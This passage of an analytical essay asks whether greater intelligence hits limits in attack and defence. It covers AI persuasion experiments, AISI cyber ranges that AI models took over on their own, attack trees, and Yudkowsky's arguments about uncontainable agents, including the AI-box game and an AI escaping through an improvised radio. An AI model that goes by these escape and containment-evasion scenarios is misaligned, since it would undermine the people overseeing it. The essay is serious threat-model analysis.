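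The evidence that chaos limits prediction is much thinner for people than for the weather. Heninger and Johnson consider it established that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically in some conditions and non-chaotically in others. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they call it only plausible that some human abilities depend on the amplification of atomic-scale uncertainty. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and whether some stable level between atoms and behaviour stops the uncertainty from growing. They are less careful in their introduction, where they list predicting the brain among the tasks that have a ceiling.

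Even if Heninger and Johnson are right about the brain, the effect on security depends on what the attacker needs to predict. An attacker may be unable to predict whether a particular guard will leave his post at 2.14 next Thursday morning, but might need only one of 500 employees to type a password into a false login page. If each employee has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is over 99.99 per cent, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, although in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

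Much of what people do is also stable despite chaos in single neurons. An employee who starts work at nine will probably arrive at about nine tomorrow, and that may be all a burglar needs to know.

A defender who needs to be unpredictable can use dice. Suppose a van carries cash by one of ten routes, and the driver rolls a ten-sided die just before leaving. A robber who can block only one route has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right one, however well he understands the driver. Greater intelligence cannot raise this ceiling because the robber lacks the necessary information, as does someone trying to break a one-time pad. Choosing the route by instinct would give weaker protection, because people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns, such as avoiding whatever they did last time, and a good predictor can exploit them.

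### Steering without prediction

An attacker may not need a long forecast if they can watch how the target responds and adjust. Someone balancing a broomstick on one hand cannot predict where it will lean in ten seconds. If the tilt doubles every fifth of a second, an error grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰ in that time, or about a million billion. But the person can keep the stick up for as long as they watch it and keep moving their hand. If they correct the tilt ten times a second, an error grows by only about 40 per cent between corrections.

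Good pinball players rely on feedback too. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. They can play for hours without predicting a dozen bounces, so the calculation about the three disks, though correct, doesn't limit their scores. Engineers likewise use fast sensors and magnets to confine the hot, unstable gas in an experimental fusion reactor, although they could not predict its motion for long.

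Chaos can even help someone trying to steer a system. Small pushes grow as small errors do, so a weak push at the right moment can have a large effect.

Control also has limits. According to a theorem in control theory, stabilising a simple system whose errors grow at a rate λ requires at least λ/ln 2 bits of information about it per second. Balancing a broomstick requires at least five bits per second. No amount of intelligence reduces that minimum, and a controller who loses sight of the stick will soon drop it. Steering is also harder against an opponent, who may undo each push if they can see and respond as quickly.

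A manipulator in a conversation can read each reply before choosing the next message, so they don't need to predict replies far in advance. Unpredictability therefore protects a person better against a single letter than against a long conversation. Ending the conversation removes the feedback, which is one benefit of the common advice to hang up on a caller who claims to be from the bank and ring the bank's published number.

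### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. They argued that so much of the uncertainty in these tasks is irreducible that trained people already perform close to the limit. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

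Forecasting contests show what irreducible uncertainty means. They usually use the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. The best forecast is then 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A superintelligence with the same information could not do better.

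In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing contest called ForecastBench, compared language models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, it gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. It projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

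These results supported Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at the time, and a tie would still be compatible with it. To refute it, a model would have to beat a trained team by a clear margin. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' score of 0.081 is irreducible, so we can't tell from the scores how much forecasts could still improve.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

The evidence about persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and participants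 were not told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The tournament winners in the table below were the top performers among 1,154 members of the public. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

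| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the first two experiments, the researchers' highest estimate for any individual person was four points below the AI's average.

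The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number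 of accurate claims did.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When offered a new bonus, people who had talked about Save the Children gave no more to the charity than the control group did. This falls some way short of the precise, long-term control that Heninger and Johnson had in mind.

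### A person who knows what is coming

These experiments refute the broad claim that AI cannot out-persuade trained people, at least in short typed conversations between strangers. They barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. They also had no reason to be wary. A bank clerk who is trained to spot fraud, expects attempts at it, and could lose her job by giving in is a very different target.

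The AI's lead was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less, which is mildly encouraging for the clerk, who knows her own procedures well. But participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not help much, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

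The closest test of whether a forewarned person can resist persuasion is an informal game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played an AI system confined to a computer, and another person played its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper knew that Yudkowsky would ask to be let out, believed that nothing could persuade them to agree, and stood to lose money if they did. By Yudkowsky's account, he won three of the five games using only typed conversation. The games are weak evidence about real guards, because he has kept the transcripts secret, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and releasing a pretend AI harms nobody. But they suggest that advance warning and a firm intention to refuse do not reduce an attacker's chance of success to zero, even when the attacker is human.

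### Whether the effects level off

If persuasion has a ceiling, messages should eventually stop getting more persuasive as models improve. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) compared messages from 24 language models on American political issues. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the benefit of size came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

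Persuasion has more room to improve in conversation than in a single message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) studied 19 models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them added about 1.6 points to their effect. At that rate, doubling an effect of 13 points would take about eight more tenfold increases, or a hundred million times as much computing. But training a model to persuade could raise its effect by much more than a tenfold increase in computing would. Someone who looked only at a model's size would therefore have underestimated how persuasive it could become.

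Logarithmic growth of this kind has no upper bound, but reading speed may limit persuasion, at least by sheer volume. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or about 3,400 in the 14 minutes of a typical conversation. The AI was already writing about 1,900, so doubling its output would have exceeded what the participant could read. Restricting the AI to a third as many claims had reduced its persuasive effect by about four points. If the same relationship held for larger numbers of claims, filling the rest of the time would add only about two points.

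That estimate assumes that a more intelligent system would write more of the same kind of text. It might instead find the argument that matters most to a particular reader, and nobody has measured how much that would add to its persuasiveness. It might also talk to the same person every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may talk with AI many times, and that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

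## What each further step of intelligence buys

In the studies of chatbots, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about the same number of points to its persuasiveness, so persuasiveness followed a logarithmic curve. Where nobody has proved a fixed bound, people disagree about whether attacks follow a curve like this or one of two others.

Suppose a company's network has 80 machines, and the number an attacker can take over depends on the attacker's capability, k. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of k lets the attacker take over six more. On a saturating curve, the attacker can take over 40k/(k + 4) machines, which approaches 40 as k grows but never reaches it. On a threshold curve, one server controls all 80 machines, and only an attacker with a capability of at least 32 can break into it.

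| Capability k | Logarithmic | Saturating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 26 | 27 | 0 |
| 16 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 32 | 38 | 36 | 80 |
| 64 | 44 | 38 | 80 |
| 4,096 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

Over the first four doublings, the logarithmic and saturating columns never differ by more than one machine, even though the logarithmic attacker eventually takes the whole network and the saturating attacker takes only half. The threshold attacker takes no machines up to a capability of 16, so up to that point its column looks the same as that of an attacker who can never take any.

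The shape also depends on what the defender cares about, and smooth growth in the attacker's skill can look like a threshold to the defender. If the company cares only about its payroll, which is on the 35th machine the attacker would reach, the logarithmic attacker fails at every capability up to 16 and succeeds at 32.

### The case for steeply diminishing returns

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that intelligence will be slow to build on itself. Vernor Vinge had predicted that a machine cleverer than people would design a still cleverer one in less time, and that this would continue at an increasing pace. Naam replies that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In chemistry, exact calculations are impractical for more than a few electrons, and the work needed for even the fastest approximations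 grows with the square of the problem's size.

If designing a mind is equally hard, Naam says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40 per cent better than itself. The next improvement would be 19 per cent, and all the improvements together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

A simple model reproduces these figures. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, which takes 4 units. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it does 8 units, enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83. That mind does 11.3 units and designs one of intelligence 3.36. The series approaches 4, at which point a machine has only enough time to design its equal.

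This curve levels off, but the ceiling comes from assuming that each AI has the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If each one could start from its predecessor's design and do only the extra work, intelligence would keep rising forever under the same N² rule, by almost 2 each round.

Naam's other evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. This has produced a roughly constant doubling time, with no sudden takeoff. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, which is much faster than his N² calculation allows. William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, thought neither side could settle the matter because the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

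A blog post from about January 2018 by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, uses chess to make a similar case. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's intelligence I might grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. With the constant set to 1,

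dI/dT = log I.

When the time T is large, the solution is close to T log T. The growth rate of T log T is log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T + log log T, so the two sides of the equation differ only by small terms. With natural logarithms, T log T rises from 461 at T = 100 to 6,908 at T = 1,000, so intelligence grows about 15-fold when the time grows tenfold. By contrast, a quantity that doubled at every step would pass 10³⁰ by the hundredth step.

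Princeton CITP finds this plausible but says we can't know for sure. Even if it is right, T log T has no ceiling. The straight line in chess is also less reassuring than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A program that gained 50 points a year would be a 10 to 1 favourite against its original version after eight years and a 1,000 to 1 favourite after 24. A defence that nobody updates is in the same position as the original version.

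Both arguments are about how fast machines could improve themselves, so if the arguments are correct, defenders have more time to prepare but no new reason to trust any particular defence.

### Branwen's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies to Naam by breaking the argument into premises: most tasks that matter are computationally hard; hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals; solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards; and slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. The conclusion needs every premise, and Branwen thinks each is doubtful or false.

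He objects to the first premise because proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that sees badly follows barcodes stuck to the floor.

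This objection is stronger for some security problems than for others. Designers intend ciphers to be hard to break in the average case too. An attacker also can't use an approximate answer, because a 128-bit key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. Breaking into a company's network is more like planning a route, because any path that reaches the target will do.

Branwen also points out that an agent can solve larger problems by writing faster code, building special chips or buying more computers, which Naam's calculation leaves out. How much the extra computing power helps depends on how quickly the problem gets harder. With a million times as much, an attacker can solve a problem 1,000 times larger if the work grows as n², but if it grows as 2ⁿ, n can increase by only 20. More resources therefore largely overcome the difficulty in Naam's own example but do little against a well-designed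 cipher.

Branwen also objects to an earlier version of Naam's post, in which the AI designs a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

Branwen illustrates the rewards of intelligence by comparing neuron counts across animals. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat has about 11 times as many, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before, and he remarks that cats are worse at catching mice than you would expect from their neuron counts. Yet people have remade the planet and driven many species to extinction. The comparison is loose, because people also inherit knowledge from earlier generations, but it shows that larger brains can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns.

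### Small advantages and repeated tries

Branwen's answer to the last premise is that small advantages accumulate, and he illustrates it with chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2882, and Komodo, probably the top engine in 2016, had a rating of 3358. For a gap of 476 points, the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If p is the chance of winning a game and q is the chance of losing it, the chance of winning at least three games out of five is

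p⁵ + 5p⁴q + 10p³q².

With p = 0.94 and q = 0.06, this comes to about 99.8 per cent. Carlsen would win about one game in 17, but only one match in 500.

The calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning, although a draw counts as half a point. An engine that won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest would also have an expected score of 0.94. It would never lose a five-game match, and would fail to win only if it drew all five games, about once in 40,000 matches. So ignoring draws doesn't weaken Branwen's conclusion about Carlsen. Ignoring them would matter in tic-tac-toe, where a careful player draws every game, because repetition only magnifies an existing advantage and a stronger opponent would gain nothing by playing 500 games.

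Yudkowsky and Soares also believe small advantages decide contests. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they claim small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and compound extremely quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, but smallpox and many local allies also helped the Spanish, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from better technology and planning.

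The page's argument from speed is better. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person, getting through 27 years of thinking in a day.

An advantage compounds only over repeated tries. A player who wins 60 per cent of games against a certain opponent will win 68 per cent of best-of-five matches and about 98 per cent of best-of-101 matches. An attacker who has a copy of a program can test ideas on it all day without risk, but one facing a safe that locks after three wrong codes gets only three guesses, however fast they think.

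Repetition can also work against the attacker. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a failure at any of them ends it. An attacker who succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time completes only 14 per cent of attacks. Human players lost winning positions to Leela for the same reason. If the success rate at each step rises to 99 per cent, the attacker completes 72 per cent of attacks. A small improvement at each step turns a plan that usually fails into one that usually works, and to the defender this looks much like a threshold.

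### Attacks on simulated networks

The best measurements of this kind come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

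AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole chain, in three of ten attempts. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed both ranges.

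AISI published results for its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, on 1 December. It had planted a route through each earlier network but not this one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as three separately administered domains, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on each machine, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover a stored form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account.

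| Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
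| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Progress on The Last Ones looks gradual when measured by the average number of steps, which rose from 16 to 22, but more like a threshold when measured by complete runs, which went from none to three in ten. Zero Energy looks even more like a threshold, because OpenAI models released within a few months of each other went from complete failure to complete success.

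The true jump may be smaller than it looks. A model that solved Zero Energy 78 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of solving it 12 times in a row. AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). But other tests suggest the improvement was large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

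As the models improved, they solved all three of these ranges. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models solved it the first time AISI used the range.

This is strong evidence against relying on a well-configured network to hold off better models, but weak evidence about ceilings in general. AISI's first two ranges could not have had a ceiling, because each contained a route that a capable enough attacker was bound to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, but it ran ordinary Windows systems, which nobody had proved free of flaws. The same models would have failed if the only way in had been to guess a random 256-bit key.

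### Networks with someone defending them

The ranges were also easier than a well-defended network of the same design. In the spring tests, AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and AISI did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's stronger security features because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. Vishal Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version will have stronger isolation and test models from both outside and inside the network.

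A security team could make a great difference because it can end an attack after a single mistake. If a team had a 1 per cent chance of catching each of 300 suspicious actions, the attacker would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. A more capable attacker would presumably take fewer suspicious actions, but nobody has published a good measurement of how many fewer. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rates fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company sells AI security tools, so its figures need independent confirmation.

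Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review Zero Energy's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks its tests understate what the models can do and sees no evidence that progress will slow. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

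### How long a slow curve protects a defender

AISI has also estimated how fast models are improving at smaller hacking tasks. It measures the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

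The estimate is rough because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The trend measures progress over time, and developers were spending more on each generation of models, so a steady doubling time doesn't show how much each increase in intelligence contributed.

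Even so, the trend suggests roughly how long a slow curve might protect a defender. In the network of 80 machines, the logarithmic and saturating attackers both hold 32 machines at a capability of 16. The saturating attacker would never take the rest, while the logarithmic attacker would need eight more doublings of capability to do so. Those doublings would take just over three years if capability doubled every 4.7 months, and a little over five years if it doubled every 8 months.

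Defenders may also get some warning, because the most capable models are usually restricted before anyone can download similar ones. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading downloadable models matched the hacking ability of restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI did not know whether downloadable models would catch up with Mythos as quickly.

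A few years of protection may be enough for a company that only has to keep a design secret until launch. Someone guarding a sample of a lethal virus indefinitely would have to keep replacing the defence before attackers could beat it. If each replacement had a 95 per cent chance of arriving in time, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that ten in a row would. If a defence had a low enough ceiling, more intelligent attackers would not make it necessary to replace it.

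## Routes around a barrier that holds

A defence that no amount of intelligence can break stops an attacker only if the attacker has to go through it. American analysts could not read the VENONA passages that Soviet clerks had enciphered with one-time pad pages that were used only once, but a clerk who had seen the original telegram could have told them what it said without anyone breaking the cipher.

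### The best route sets the attacker's chance

Suppose an attacker can choose among several routes, each made up of stages that must all succeed. If the stages succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a route is the product of the chances at its stages. An attacker who knows these chances and can try only one route will pick the best, so the chance of success is

P = max over routes (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ),

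where p₁ to pₙ are the chances at the stages of a route. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) defines the probability of the likeliest attack in the same way.

For example, a company sends the design of a new engine to its factory, enciphered with a one-time pad. A competitor has three ways to get it, with these invented chances:

| Route | First stage | Second stage | Chance |
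|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Intercept the message: 0.9 | Read it without the pad: 0 | 0 |
| Computer | Break into the factory's network: 0.3 | Find the deciphered design: 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Employee | Get to know an engineer: 0.5 | Persuade the engineer to hand it over: 0.2 | 0.10 |

The competitor chooses the computer and succeeds 24 per cent of the time. If the company had used a weaker cipher that the competitor could break one time in five, the first route would have succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and the competitor would still have chosen the computer. The perfect cipher therefore protects the company no better than the weak one against an attacker with one try. It does help against an attacker who can try all three routes, reducing the chance of success from 44 per cent to 32 per cent.

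Greater intelligence could raise every number in the table except the zero. If both probabilities on the computer route rose to 0.9, the competitor would get the design 81 per cent of the time without learning anything about the cipher.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, drew the routes to an attacker's goal as a branching diagram. His diagram for PGP, an email encryption program, showed that an attacker could more easily read the message on its owner's screen, steal the key, or guess the passphrase that protected the key than break the ciphers. He argued that a longer key helps only if the attacker tries to break the encryption.

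Intelligence agencies seem to get around strong encryption in this way. Drawing on Edward Snowden's leaks, Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped the cables between data centres and obtained keys by legal order. None of these required a mathematical breakthrough. Branwen concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

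### Stages that are not independent

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the wrong answer when the same work gets an attacker through two of them. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give an example with costs, in which an intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a locked office door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and forging a badge costs $100. If each barrier needed a separate badge, the cheapest attack would be to distract the guard and follow an employee, for $110. But one badge opens both, so forging it is cheapest, at $100.

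The same mistake can be much larger with probabilities. If a forged badge has a 50 per cent chance of working at each of two readers, and both make identical checks, multiplying the probabilities gives the intruder a 25 per cent chance of getting in. The actual chance is 50 per cent, because a badge that passes the first reader will also pass the second. Dependence can also help the defender, as when a failed attempt at the turnstile alerts the guard at the door.

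Defenders also need realistic numbers to put into the formula. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) estimated these numbers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of about 600 techniques that security experts have seen in real attacks. They counted how often attackers had used each technique for a given purpose. The catalogue does not record how often a technique works, and it cannot include one that nobody has noticed.

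A more basic difficulty is that the defender can take the maximum only over the routes on the list, and an omitted route can make the true maximum higher. So even with perfect numbers, the calculation gives only a minimum for the attacker's chance of success. Establishing a ceiling also requires an argument that the list is complete. Schneier recommends giving the diagram to other people and adding to it over several months, but he accepts that it may still omit an attack.

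### When every route passes through one stage

A stage with no chance of success makes the whole attack impossible only if every route includes it. More generally, if every route includes a stage whose chance of success is at most c, then P cannot exceed c, because multiplying by the other stages' chances cannot increase it.

The company could put its cipher in this position by destroying the pad and every readable copy of the engine design, provided nobody remembered the design. Only the intercepted message would then be left, and neither an attacker nor the company could recover the design from it.

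Some physical laws block every route without any such sacrifice. Mars never comes much closer to Earth than 55 million kilometres, which light takes about three minutes to cross. So nobody on Earth can stop a machine on Mars within a minute of deciding to, whether by radio, by bribery or by some method that only a superintelligence would think of. But physical laws seldom rule out what defenders want to prevent, such as a competitor reading the engine design.

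### Ways to win a real chess game

Yudkowsky doubts that people can list all the routes around a barrier in real situations. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted his articles on AI, claims that almost all real problems are in rich domains, or could be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. In a rich domain, we can neither search all the options nor rule outcomes out.

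His example is a game of chess between two people in a room. A player who wanted to win could

- choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent,
- annoy the opponent, or try to make them forget something,
- bribe them with sweets or a promise to lose later games,
- drug or shoot them,
- switch the pieces while they look away,
- pay off the referees, or
- sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

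Yudkowsky adds two stranger possibilities. The player, like Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program, might use an improvised radio to reach the internet and build a smarter agent there, which would rearrange the universe to look as though the player had won. Or the player might get whatever winning was supposed to bring in an entirely different way.

Most of these need no great intelligence, and cheats have long bribed officials and moved pieces. Only the first is ordinary chess, and Leela's victories from lost positions show how much such play can achieve. The last matters most when choosing a threat model. If a player wants the prize money, a defender who has secured the board, the clock and the referees has still left the money unguarded.

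Because "almost all" is vague, Arbital also gives a working version of the claim. It says that we should assign at least a 1/3 probability to a superintelligence being "cognitively uncontainable", unless its options are as limited as those of a certain theorem-proving machine. An agent is uncontainable in this sense if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. (One surviving copy of the article prints the probability as "13", having lost the fraction's slash.)

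Yudkowsky gives no calculation for the 1/3, and it is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because an uncontainable agent might have surprising strategies that all fail to open the safe. Still, the number would matter to someone guarding a lethal virus. If there were a 1/3 chance that the attacker had unforeseen strategies, and a 1 in 10 chance that one of those would then work, the guard would face a 1 in 30 chance of disaster from those strategies alone.

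Even in a world with many possible actions, not every agent is dangerous, also because some agents can take only a few of them. Yudkowsky points out that a beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but knows it won't knock the board over. The program searches only legal moves and has no means of making any others. An attacker needs both an unusual strategy and a way to carry it out.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

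The standard evidence that unlisted routes exist is an experiment described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but he provided only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches to connect them.

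An evolutionary algorithm designed the circuits. It generated a set of random switch settings, gave each a score, and made the next set by combining and slightly altering those that scored best. It tested each circuit on real transistors, rather than in simulation, by setting the switches and measuring the output for about two milliseconds.

The algorithm made no progress when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, because oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance. He therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Ten of the twenty runs then produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target rate.

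Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have acted as radio receivers, a design nobody had anticipated, and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The successful oscillators also depended on conditions nobody had planned for. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the rate by as much as 30 per cent. The circuits did not oscillate in simulation, even though the researchers included all the stray electrical effects they expected.

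The experiment is good evidence that a physical device can have inputs its designer never considered, and that a search can find them without understanding any physics. So it doesn't show an upper limit on what an attacker who did understand physics could find. Yudkowsky himself notes that an AI system can surprise people by searching where they have trouble looking, even if it is less competent than they are.

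The experiment is much weaker evidence about a deliberate attack. The circuits received signals, whereas the program in Yudkowsky's story has to send them in a form that another machine will act on. The algorithm could rewire the transistors, which ordinary software cannot do. It also got immediate feedback on each attempt, while an attacker sealed inside a computer might get none and have to succeed on the first try. Bird and Layzell add that circuits like these do not always work when conditions change, so an attacker who relied on such an effect would need to know the target's surroundings very well.

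### Influences too small to use

Defenders can reply that an influence may be real but useless. Yudkowsky's own example is the pull of a pebble on the Moon. If somebody on the side of the Earth facing the Moon raised a 100-gram pebble by ten metres and held it there for an hour, its slightly stronger pull would move the Moon by about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres, roughly a hundred-trillionth of the width of a proton. The actual movement would be even smaller, because the Earth would move very slightly the other way and cancel nearly all of the effect.

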